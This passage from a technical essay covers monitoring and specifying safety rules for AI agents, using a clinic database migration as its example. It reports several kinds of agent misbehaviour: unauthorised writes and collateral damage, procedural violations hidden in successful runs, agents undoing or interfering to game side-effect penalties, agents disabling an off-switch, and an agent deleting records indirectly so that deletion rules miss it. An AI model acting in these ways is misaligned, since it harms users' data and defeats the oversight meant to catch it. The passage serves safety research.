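The freshness rule applies to every write, including switching the clinic's software to the new database, so the agent has to verify again between the switch and the deletion. If the clinic considers this unnecessary, it can replace *write* with two statements, *copy* and *switch*, and apply the rule only to *copy*. Writes by other people are a harder problem, because the trace contains only the agent's actions. When reception registers eleven patients in the old database, the trace contains no write, and the automaton stays in Verified. The clinic would have to lock the database, as before, or add the database's log to the trace.

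Planners have a notation for similar conditions. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes a planning problem with a domain file, which gives the actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file, which gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. PDDL3, an extension by Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long, adds trajectory constraints, which are conditions on the states that a plan passes through. A constraint can require a fact to hold *always*, *sometime*, *at most once*, *within* a given time, or *sometime before* another fact does.

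The constraint "the backup is verified sometime before the old records are gone" has the same weakness as the precedence rule. The clinic could instead add the fact "verified since the last write" to the domain file and make it a precondition of *delete*. *Verify* would make the fact true and *write* would make it false, so it would track the same distinction as the automaton's Verified and Unverified states.

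### Verdicts on an unfinished run

While the agent is working, a monitor has only the beginning of the trace. If it treated that beginning as a complete run, it would report a violation every time the agent received a credential, because the agent wouldn't have revoked it yet. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues therefore use four verdicts, which they adapted from work on infinite traces:

- **Permanently satisfied:** the trace so far satisfies the formula, and so does every continuation.
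- **Currently satisfied:** the trace so far satisfies the formula, but some continuation violates it.
- **Currently violated:** the trace so far violates the formula, but some continuation satisfies it.
- **Permanently violated:** the trace so far violates the formula, and so does every continuation.

The rule "every issued credential is eventually revoked", or G (*issue* → F *revoke*), is currently satisfied before any credential is issued, currently violated after *issue*, and currently satisfied again after *revoke*. It never reaches a permanent verdict during the run, because another credential could always be issued and the agent could always revoke one later. Xiao and colleagues' monitor blocks an action only if the action causes a permanent violation, so it would never block an action to enforce this rule.

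The formula is also wrong because it doesn't distinguish one credential from another. The clinic's agent needs two credentials, one for each database. The trace *issue, issue, revoke* satisfies the formula because a revocation follows both *issue* actions, even though one credential still works. The clinic needs a separate formula for each credential, with statements such as *issue-old* and *revoke-old*.

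A program can compute the verdict for each automaton state in advance by checking whether a trace ending in that state is acceptable and which states are still reachable from it. For the precedence and freshness rules together, Unverified and Verified both mean "currently satisfied", and Broken means "permanently violated". For the precedence rule alone, Verified means "permanently satisfied", since nothing can break that rule after the first verification. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that monitoring can stop once a verdict is permanent. A clinic with only the precedence rule could therefore switch off its monitor on the second day, and the monitor would not be running when the agent made the backup stale.

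Verdicts can also trigger further rules. De Giacomo and colleagues describe compensation, where a second rule takes effect once the first has been permanently violated. For example, if the agent deletes records too early, it must restore them from the backup and tell the manager. Without such rules, an objective gives the agent no guidance after its first serious mistake. The method uses LDLf because LTLf can't, in general, describe which unfinished traces could still satisfy a given LTLf formula.

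### Deadlines

A deadline makes the credential rule a safety property, so the monitor can report a forgotten credential during the run. To keep the formula short, suppose that the agent must revoke a credential within two actions of its issue:

G (*issue* → Xʷ (*revoke* ∨ Xʷ *revoke*))

After *issue, write*, the rule is currently satisfied because the agent still has one action left in which to revoke the credential. After *issue, write, write*, it is permanently violated, even if the agent revokes the credential later.

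A deadline written with the weak next can be satisfied even if the agent never revokes the credential. If the agent stops right after a credential is issued, the run contains no later actions, so the agent has missed no deadline, but the credential still works. With the ordinary next, this run would break the rule, but only at its end, because until then the agent could still have revoked the credential. The clinic should check the deadline with the weak next during the run, and check the original rule, which has no deadline, when the run ends.

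LTLf measures time in steps rather than hours, and in Xiao and colleagues' system each action by the agent is one step. The clinic's agent might take a thousand actions in an hour of copying and none during a day of waiting for the manager, so "within twenty actions" could mean a minute or a day. To express a one-day deadline, the clinic could have a clock add an entry to the trace every hour and set the limit at 24 of these entries. The clock must run independently of the agent, because otherwise an idle agent would add no entries and the deadline would never arrive.

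### Margins and probabilities

Signal temporal logic (STL) attaches real-time intervals to its operators, so a formula can require revocation within 24 hours of issue. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, such as "free disk space is above 50 GB". STL also assigns each formula a margin, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For the disk space example, the margin at any moment is the free space minus 50 GB. The margin for "always" is the smallest margin over the interval, and the margin for "eventually" is the largest. If free space reaches a minimum of 53 GB, the margin for "always above 50 GB" is 3 GB.

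A shrinking margin can serve as a warning. At the clinic, it could have alerted someone before the agent ran short of disk space and deleted the backup. But such margins add little to rules about approval, because the manager has either approved or not.

Probabilistic logics limit how often something may happen. In probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), the clinic could write P≤0.001 [F *record-lost*], meaning that the probability of ever losing a record is at most one in a thousand. Checking this requires a model of how likely each step is, usually a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. Without a model, the clinic would need about 3,000 independent runs without a loss to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand.

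Randomness in an agent's behaviour is no reason to loosen the rule it must follow. Dantas and colleagues argue that deterministic specifications are a poor match for language models, whose behaviour is partly random, and only one of the 38 studies they reviewed uses a probabilistic model. They are right that people need estimates of how often agents fail, but the clinic can forbid early deletion outright and separately estimate how often the agent would attempt it.

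### Translating plain requirements

Few clinics employ anyone who can write temporal logic, so a clinic might have a language model translate its requirements. The translation can contain two kinds of error. A syntactic error breaks the rules of the notation, and a program can detect it at once. A semantic error produces a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning, such as one that states only the precedence rule when the clinic also wanted the freshness rule.

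Dantas and colleagues report that language models produce syntactically valid LTL more than 90% of the time. They report semantic correctness of 44.4% to 86.11% for LTL, depending on how the system resolves ambiguities, and 24.8% to 34.2% for PDDL. They treat the PDDL range as central evidence that specification is the field's bottleneck.

The survey *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) cites *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 145,918 planning problems with English descriptions. Zuo and colleagues tested models on part of it. The problems come from three simple domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, and painting floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact ("b1 is on the table"), while others summarise ("invert each stack").

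To grade an answer, a program turns the initial state and the goal into graphs, adds any unstated facts that the goal implies, and checks whether the graphs match those of the correct answer. This is stricter than the usual test, which checks only whether a planner can solve the problem. When GPT-4o was given no examples, a program could read 96.1% of the files it wrote and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem.

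The 34.2% is the score of a different model, Gemma 2 27B, after Zuo and colleagues had trained it further on the benchmark's training problems. The 24.8% is from a model without that training, and both models date from 2024, so the two figures don't give a general range for language models. Many of the errors occurred because the models declared types for the objects, which two of the three domains don't use. The models had probably seen versions of those domains that do. Accuracy rose considerably when the graders ignored this mistake, which is closer to an error of form than a misunderstanding of the task.

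More importantly, the language models wrote only the problem file. Zuo and colleagues gave them the domain file, which already contained every precondition and effect. Dantas and colleagues cite the result to warn against verifying plans with planning models whose preconditions and effects are wrong. The warning is reasonable, but the benchmark didn't test whether language models write preconditions and effects correctly. It also covers only a basic part of PDDL, without trajectory constraints, so a language model's score on it is weak evidence of how well that model would translate "after every write, no delete until verify".

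Other studies give mixed evidence. Tantakoun and colleagues report that one system, TIC, reached nearly 100% accuracy on a set of planning domains with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model. TIC has the model write an intermediate description, refines it, and passes it through a logical reasoner. This result isn't directly comparable with Planetarium's because the domains differ and the standard of correctness may differ too. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) found that models had more trouble translating descriptions that sound like ordinary speech than descriptions made from templates. Every model made semantic errors, and weaker models often made syntax errors too. Planetarium's descriptions come from templates, so real requirements may be harder to translate than its problems.

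Because formulas can be converted to automata, a program can help people choose between two candidate translations of a requirement by finding a short trace that satisfies one and violates the other. For the clinic's precedence rule with and without the freshness rule, such a trace is *verify, write, delete*. The records manager can decide whether the agent should be allowed to do that without reading any logic. This method can't find a requirement that every candidate omits.

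### The review behind these figures

Dantas and colleagues conducted a systematic review, fixing their search terms and selection criteria before they began. They followed the PRISMA 2020 guidelines for reporting such reviews but did not register their plan in advance. Between 20 and 29 May 2026, they searched six databases with eight search strings and found 71 distinct records. They excluded 24 after reading titles and abstracts and nine more after reading the full text, leaving 38 studies, 23 of them peer reviewed.

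In September, three authors, including the one who had made the original selection alone, independently judged the 37 records from a repeated search. All three agreed on 32 of them. Their agreement score was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the repeated search returned only 13 of the original 38 studies. The check therefore suggests that the selection criteria are clear, but it is much weaker evidence that another search would find the same studies.

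The review rates the evidence for its nine main claims with GRADE, a system from clinical medicine. Each claim starts at High and loses a level for each of these problems it has: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. Seven claims ended at Very Low and two at Moderate. Very Low means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one, though the claim may still be right about the general direction. The PDDL figures are rated Very Low because they have every problem except conflicting results.

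Even these ratings are generous by GRADE's guidelines, under which observational studies start at Low. Dantas and colleagues started at High because they consider a benchmark with fixed tasks closer to a controlled study. They advise readers who prefer the stricter standard to lower every rating by one level, which would leave no claim above Low.

One of the two claims rated Moderate is that language models write syntactically valid LTL more than 90% of the time. This claim rests mainly on four studies. In the September check, all three raters judged three of them to be outside the review's scope, because they translate English into temporal logic in general and involve no agent. The 44.4% to 86.11% range for semantic correctness in LTL comes from one of those three studies. That range is the most relevant figure for rules like the clinic's, but it is not among the nine claims the review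 rated.

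## Measuring an agent's effects on the world

Suppose the clinic's agent changes a setting in the old database so that the software discards records more than a day old. That night, the software deletes every record in the database. The trace contains a *write* but no *delete*, so the agent has followed every rule about deletions.

The same gap lets an agent overwrite records with blanks, and a rule about the database's state closes it. The rule "Until the manager approves, the old database holds every record that anyone has entered in it" becomes false when records disappear, whichever command removed them. But someone then has to read the state and decide what to compare it with.

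### Comparing the state before and after a run

The simplest method compares snapshots of the state before and after the run and sorts the differences. Some changes are required, such as the arrival of every record in the new database. Others are permitted, such as new log entries. No other changes are allowed.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is an early model for such tests, with 165 customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer while the agent looks up and changes orders or bookings. When the conversation ends, a program compares the whole database with the one correct final database and checks that the agent told the customer any facts the task required. The run therefore fails if the agent makes an extra change or misses a required one. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, and it had only about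 a 25% chance of completing the same shop task in all eight of eight attempts.

This test has no category of permitted changes, so each task must have exactly one acceptable outcome. To make sure of that, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and rewrote the customers' instructions as needed. AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues released in the same year, has 750 tasks in which the agent writes programs to operate nine apps. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes its tests as small programs that check the state to see whether the task was completed and whether anything changed that shouldn't have. These tests are less rigid because they can ignore details that don't matter.

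Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, put the same idea into formulas. They describe the state as a long list of elements, each with a value before the run (old), a correct final value (target) and an actual final value (new):

- T, the required changes, is the number of elements where target ≠ old.
- M, the correct changes, is the number where target ≠ old and new = target.
- M_b, the unintended changes, is the number where target = old and new ≠ target.

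The completion rate is M/T and the "misbehaving rate" is M_b/T. A run succeeds only if the first is 1 and the second is 0. The count leaves out timestamps and random identifiers, which differ from run to run without making the result wrong. Li and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 47 tasks in seven simulated applications, and gave three people the same tools and instructions:

| | Success | Completion rate | Misbehaving rate |
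|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.6% | 97.7% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 85.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.7% | 81.2% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.1% | 24.6% | 1.4% |

GPT-5.1 caused the least unintended change of any model, but it also did the least, averaging 2.6 valid tool calls per task against 10.2 for Gemini 3 Flash. It often gave up after an error. Other models caused unintended changes by assuming that they were starting from an empty state. In one example, the agent added items to a shopping cart and checked out without checking its contents, so it also bought a banana left there earlier.

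The misbehaving rate divides the number of unintended changes by T, the number of changes the task requires, so it shouldn't be read as a measure of harm. Suppose the clinic has 10,000 patients and the agent ruins all 40 staff accounts during the migration. Each patient record has to appear in one database and disappear from the other, and one setting has to change, so T is 20,001 and the misbehaving rate is only 0.2%. The run still correctly fails, because any unintended change fails it.

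Comparing two snapshots also misses any change that the agent made and then reversed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a benchmark of 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, which avoids this problem by examining every successful write during the run. The paper defines collateral damage as any write that the user didn't authorise, apart from a few bookkeeping changes. If the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on the linked internal ticket, the comment is collateral damage.

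Eleven models reached the goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs and caused collateral damage in 15.2%. The damage rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and task success was a poor predictor of it. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both completed about 88% of the tasks, but GPT-5.4 caused damage in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Telling three of the models to ask for confirmation cut their damage by 52% to 71% but lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

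*Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that 12.8% of successful runs contained collateral damage, but about three quarters of these damaging runs came from 45 tasks with ambiguous requests. In those tasks the agent should ask a question, and any write counts as damage. They have no goal conditions, so every run counts as a success. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained collateral damage, which is the better estimate of how often an agent completes a clear request but also does something it wasn't asked to do.

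All of these tests take place in closed simulations. In a working clinic, comparing snapshots would also pick up patients that reception staff register, so the clinic would again need the database's log to separate the agent's effects from everyone else's.

### What the final state leaves out

Yao and colleagues warned that passing τ-bench may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run. If an agent returns a customer's goods without getting the confirmation required by the shop's policy, the database ends up the same as if the agent had asked. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success", and *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) cites its finding that 27% to 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench contain procedural violations.

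Such figures depend heavily on what counts as a violation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored perfectly on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found that 48 of them broke a procedural rule. But one of the most common violations, sending the customer text and calling a tool in the same message, harms nobody.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concerns rules whose violation could injure someone. It places agents in 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 safety risks. The agent sees images of the room and chooses from 18 skills, such as opening, placing and wiping. Each risk has a safety condition and a trigger, which is a risky action that determines when the condition applies. A *pre-caution* must hold just before the risky action. For example, a plate must be clean before the agent puts an apple on it. A *post-caution* must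 become true at some point after the risky action. For example, an agent that turns on the stove must later turn it off. In temporal logic, a post-caution is a response rule.

If the agent puts the apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, the final state shows an apple on a clean plate. A check of that state alone would pass the run. Lu and colleagues instead test each condition when its trigger occurs, and count a task towards the safe success rate only if the agent completed it with every triggered condition met. They also report how many of the triggered conditions the agent met. The table gives results for two kinds of prompt, one with a general reminder to consider hazards and one that told the agent to list the risks before planning:

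| Model and prompt | Success | Safe success | Pre-cautions met | Post-cautions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general reminder | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o, listing risks first | 53.8% | 33.8% | 44.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general reminder | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, listing risks first | 75.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% | 84.9% |

The agents did worst on pre-cautions, which are also the conditions that a final check is most likely to miss. A final check can detect a stove that was left on, but it may miss a plate that was dirty at the wrong moment and has since been cleaned. Listing the risks helped GPT-4o take more precautions, but it completed so many fewer tasks that its safe success rate didn't change. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the exact safety conditions, it met 91.2% of those triggered and its safe success rate doubled to 67.5%. Much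 of its difficulty was therefore in noticing the hazards.

The share of conditions met covers only conditions that the agent triggered, so it can mislead when an agent does little. One small model, given the exact conditions, met 100% of its pre-cautions while completing fewer than 2% of the tasks. The models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current agents, but the gap between the two kinds of precaution is a good reason to test for both.

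IS-Bench sets no deadline for a post-caution, so an agent can leave the stove on for most of the run. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, measures how long unsafe states last. For each safety rule, it divides both the number of violations and the time spent in violation by the number of times the rule applied. After a violation, the monitor restarts once the robot recovers, so it can count a second dropped cup as well as the first.

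### General measures of side effects

Every test so far needs someone to write down the required and permitted changes for each task. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, have looked for a penalty that would discourage side effects in any task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give such penalties a common form. At each step the agent receives

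r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures the deviation between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The task reward is meant to separate intended effects from side effects. The penalty should outweigh the few seconds saved by walking through a vase, but not the reward for making an omelette, which can't be done without breaking eggs.

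One candidate for d is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. This fails because the penalty reaches its maximum at the first irreversible change, after which the agent may as well break a hundred vases as one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore consider every state that the agent could have reached. They define R(x; y), the reachability of state y from state x, as the highest expected value of γᴺ that the agent can achieve. N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes distant states count for less. Relative reachability is then the average loss:

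d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over all states y, and |S| is the number of states.

In a small version of the clinic, suppose the old database, the new database and the backup can each be full or empty, which makes eight states. The agent can copy records from any full store to an empty one or empty any store. While at least one store is full, it can reach all eight states. Once all three are empty, it can reach only that state. With γ = 1, the penalty is 0 for emptying the old database while another copy exists and 7/8 for destroying the last copy, without anyone having to specify that patient records matter. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for emptying the old database when all three stores are full is about 0.005, because putting the records back takes a step.

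However, somebody did have to choose the eight states. They don't distinguish a full database from one that lacks the eleven new patients, so the agent would receive no penalty for losing their records.

Attainable utility preservation replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from extra reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ that have nothing to do with the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the agent could expect to earn under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The definitions are:

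- Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|
- Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)
- New reward = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The agent is penalized for actions that greatly change how well it could achieve other goals, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Breaking a machine interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified. Turner and colleagues represented these other goals with randomly drawn auxiliary functions, normally 30, and found that even five were enough to prevent the side effect in one of their test worlds. If λ is above 1, the agent in those worlds never finishes its task, because finishing ends its ability to earn any other reward.

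The vertical bars in the penalty mean that it counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that escapes being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the escape. At the clinic, penalizing both would discourage the agent from issuing itself spare credentials, but also from revoking them, since giving up access reduces what the agent can do. The clinic wants that reduction, so it would have to reward revocation separately.

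### How the baseline changes the verdict

A cruder deviation measure isolates the effect of the baseline. It counts the patients whose records are in the old database in one state but not the other. The old database holds 10,000 patients on the first day, reception adds eleven on the third, and the agent empties the database with one command on the fifth.

| Baseline | Compares the present state with | Deviation after the deletion |
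|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The first day | 10,000 |
| Inaction | What would exist if the agent had never acted | 10,011, at every step until the run ends |
| Stepwise inaction | What would exist if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action | 10,011, once |
| Approved final state, as in τ-bench | What the clinic asked for | 0 |

The starting-state baseline is the worst of these for a working clinic. On the third day the deviation rises by eleven although the agent has done nothing. The agent could reduce it by deleting the new patients' records or preventing reception from registering the patients. Krakovna and colleagues call this kind of behavior interference. In one of their simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Agents trained with this baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt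 so that nobody could eat it.

The inaction baseline doesn't penalise the agent for what other people do, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent is penalised at every step that the vase remains intact. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. At the clinic, the agent would refill the old database after receiving credit for emptying it.

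Stepwise inaction is the proposed remedy for this offsetting. It penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent can't reduce the penalty by reversing the action later. In Turner and colleagues' five test worlds, attainable utility avoided every bad behaviour with the stepwise baseline, but failed two tests with the starting-state baseline and one with the inaction baseline. Relative reachability in its original form also failed two, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains as well as losses.

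The stepwise baseline also has a drawback, because it does not reward the agent for undoing its mistakes. Suppose the agent deletes the backup by mistake. It receives a penalty, and restoring the files does not cancel it. If the measure also penalises gains in ability, the agent receives a second penalty for restoring them. An objective with this baseline therefore needs a separate rule that requires the agent to repair its mistakes.

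Doing nothing can also be a dangerous baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The agent is then not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash as well.

### Delayed effects

The simple form of the stepwise baseline misses the effect of changing the expiry setting from the start of this section, because no step has a deviation of 10,011. When the agent changes the setting, no record has disappeared yet, so the state is almost the same as if the agent had done nothing. When the records disappear that night, the baseline already includes the new setting, so they disappear from the baseline too.

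The proposed reply is to compare two futures. A model predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing further, and what would happen if it did nothing from the start. In the first future the old database is empty by morning, and in the second it is full. Turner and colleagues compare the two at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues use a weighted sum over all later moments:

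Value of a state = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · V(state k steps later, if the agent does nothing)

Here V is reachability or attainable utility, the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2, …, and this γ is below 1.

The choice of comparison can make a large difference to the penalty. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent disables its own off-switch. The one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step. Comparison with actually being shut down gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their usual setting of γ = 0.996.

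But such predictions are only as accurate as the model behind them. In both sets of experiments, the agents that looked ahead had a perfect model of a tiny world. A model of the clinic would have to include the expiry setting to predict that setting's effects, and someone who had thought to include it could instead have forbidden the agent to change it. Exact relative reachability also requires comparing every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable beyond such simple worlds. A database of 10,000 records has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states even if each record can only be present or absent.

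*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to any scoring function. It adjusts λ while the agent works, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes and removes some of the guesswork in choosing λ. Because the guarantee applies over the long run, it is of little use to a clinic that migrates its records only once.

### What a gate can observe

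Before the clinic's agent deletes anything, a program at the gate can compare the two databases, restore the backup, test which credentials still work, and look for expiry settings and scheduled jobs. It can't observe whether a doctor will miss a laboratory result that the lock rejected, or whether somebody will misuse a leaked copy. *Planarian* (2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring the state that agents work on, notes that an agent runs its commands without human review and may break a live system before the user notices.

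The evidence used to check for harm also matters. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compares a language model that judged harm from the agent's trace with one that inspected the state the agent had changed. In two test environments, the trace judge found 53% of the confirmed harms, and the two judges together found 94%. On a third set of tasks, the figures were 67% and 77%. A single judge given both kinds of evidence missed more harms than the judge that saw only the state. A gate should therefore run the two checks separately and act if either finds harm. The figures cover only confirmed harms and don't show how often such a gate would stop a harmless run.

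For effects that appear only later, the gate has to use a proxy, something measurable now that stands in for the later effect. For example, successfully restoring the backup is a proxy for the clinic's ability to recover if the new database fails next month. At Warsaw, turning wheels were a proxy for a moving plane, and the proxy failed on a wet runway. To justify using a proxy, the clinic would have to follow past migrations long enough for late harms to appear, then count how many of those harms the proxy had flagged in time and how many harmless runs it had stopped. Both the agent and the database in those migrations should resemble the ones in the migrations the gate will check.

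The evidence also has to come from agents that had a reason to satisfy the proxy. A "backup verified" note may reliably predict a good backup until an agent's progress depends on writing it. A test in which a separate program restores the backup is harder to fake. Even a well-tested proxy covers only the effect it was tested for, so it is still unclear whether any set of measurable features is enough for safety.

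If the clinic can't find a proxy that meets this standard, it can keep the old database read-only for a month after the switch-over. Some of the late effects will then appear while the original records still exist.

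## Ranking safety goals that conflict

Suppose that on Friday evening the clinic's agent is halfway through deleting the old records when the new database reports errors on a part of its disk that holds 1,000 records. The agent hasn't yet deleted the old copies of those records, so pausing would protect them. But the clinic's access system can't revoke a credential until every job that uses it is finished or canceled, only the manager may cancel a job, and the manager is away until Monday. If the agent pauses, its two credentials keep working for 60 hours, and anyone who steals one can read patient records. If it finishes, it can revoke both within the hour, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the damaged part of the disk and its backup are both unreadable.

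| | Records lost, on average | Hours of live credentials | Migration finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | 120 | No |
| Finish | 1 | 2 | Yes |

The clinic's requirements don't specify whether patient data or credentials take priority. There are four common ways to combine such goals. In the formulas, Uᵢ is the expected score on goal i, E is an average over possible runs, and dᵢ is a limit the clinic sets.

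| Method | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ |
| Constrained decision process | Maximise E[reward] subject to E[costᵢ] ≤ dᵢ for every i |
| Lexicographic order | Maximise U₁, then maximise U₂ among the options that tie on U₁, and so on |
| Partially ordered rules | Choose any outcome that no other outcome beats, using whatever rankings exist between the rules |

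### Weights and limits

Suppose the clinic deducts 1,000 points for each lost record and one point for each hour of a live credential, and awards R points for finishing. Pausing scores −120 and finishing scores R − 1,002, so the agent pauses if R is below 882 and finishes if it is above. An administrator who raises R from 500 to 1,000 to make the agent more persistent also makes it take more risks with patient records, even though the penalty for losing one stays the same. A cap on the reward would prevent this if the safety weights exceed the cap. But if the agent earns a reward for each subtask, the total grows with the length of the run.

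A constrained decision process sets limits that an agent may not exceed for any amount of reward. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the framework to Altman, whose work on it dates from the 1990s. But if a clinic allows an average of one lost record per run, an agent may finish a task that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 records, because the average loss is one record. The limit treats this risk the same as losing exactly one record every time.

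Discounting can weaken the limit further. The usual formula, as in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022), multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a record lost at step 1,000 counts as about 0.00004 of a record. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) drops the discount when it limits the probability of a large cost, on the grounds that later threats often matter as much as present ones.

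Such a limit on probability is one remedy for the problem with averages. The clinic could require that the chance of losing any record is at most 1 in 10,000, which rules out finishing. But this rule treats the loss of one record and the loss of all 10,000 as equally bad. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of the loss into account by averaging the cost over the worst share q of runs:

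CVaR = (1/q) · ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, for u from 1 − q to 1

Here F⁻¹(u) is the number of records lost that a share u of runs does not exceed. If the agent finishes, one in ten of the worst 1% of runs loses 1,000 records and the rest lose none, so the CVaR is 100 records. Limiting the CVaR to one record therefore rules out finishing.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives both this kind of integral and a shorter definition, the average of all costs at or above a cutoff. The two definitions agree when costs vary smoothly, but they differ here. Since 99.9% of runs lose nothing, the cutoff for the worst 1% is zero. Every run is at or above that cutoff, so the shorter definition averages over all runs and again gives one record. A clinic whose losses are rare and large should therefore use the integral.

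In *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 4% to 6% of runs exceeded the cost limits in one set of tests. When its method limited CVaR (the average cost of a chosen share of the worst runs) instead of the average across all runs, making that share smaller reduced the number of runs over the limit. Both remedies still require estimating how often rare failures occur, which takes thousands of runs when the rate is near 1 in 1,000.

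### Strict order and slack

With a lexicographic order, the clinic only has to decide that patient data matter more than credentials. It doesn't have to say how many hours of leaving a credential live would be as bad as losing one record. On Friday evening the agent would pause. But it would also pause if the chance of losing data were one in a trillion and the credentials would stay live for a year, because any difference on the top goal settles the choice. And if verifying the backup once more always reduces the risk slightly, the agent will keep verifying it and never get to its other goals.

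The usual remedy is slack, which lets the agent give up a little on a higher goal. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it by narrowing down a set of policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Starting with all policies, Π₀, they keep only those that come close enough to the best on each goal in turn:

Πᵢ = {π in Πᵢ₋₁ : (best Jᵢ in Πᵢ₋₁) − Jᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ}

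Jᵢ(π) is the expected total score of policy π on goal i, and εᵢ is the slack. With a slack of two lost records on average, both pausing and finishing pass the first round, and finishing then ranks higher because it leaves the credentials live for less time. With a slack of half a record, only pausing passes. If the clinic measures losses by CVaR, finishing is 100 records worse than pausing, so it fails the first round even with a slack of two records.

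Skalse and colleagues point out that their method works without anyone knowing beforehand how safe the agent can be. A fixed limit set without that knowledge might be impossible to meet, or far too lax. Slack adapts because the agent measures it from the best available option. But the standard also drops if that option disappears. Suppose the slack is one record and the agent has a third option, a quick deletion that loses two records on average and closes the credentials in half an hour. While pausing is possible, the quick deletion is unacceptable. If the pause command fails, finishing becomes the best option for the data. The quick deletion is within one record of finishing, so it becomes acceptable and the agent chooses it. The clinic should therefore keep a fixed limit as well.

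Slack can also accumulate across actions. In one family of their learning algorithms, Skalse and colleagues apply a tolerance τ to each choice of action and prove that the eventual loss on the top goal is at most τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.999, a tolerance of a hundredth of a record per action could add up to ten records over the run. Their guarantee for an arbitrary tolerance covers only the two highest goals, and it applies only after training.

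### Leaving some rules unranked

Sometimes nobody has decided which of two rules matters more. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for comparing outcomes in such cases, developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. Each rule assigns an outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome complies and grows with the severity of the violation. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more severely than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less severely.

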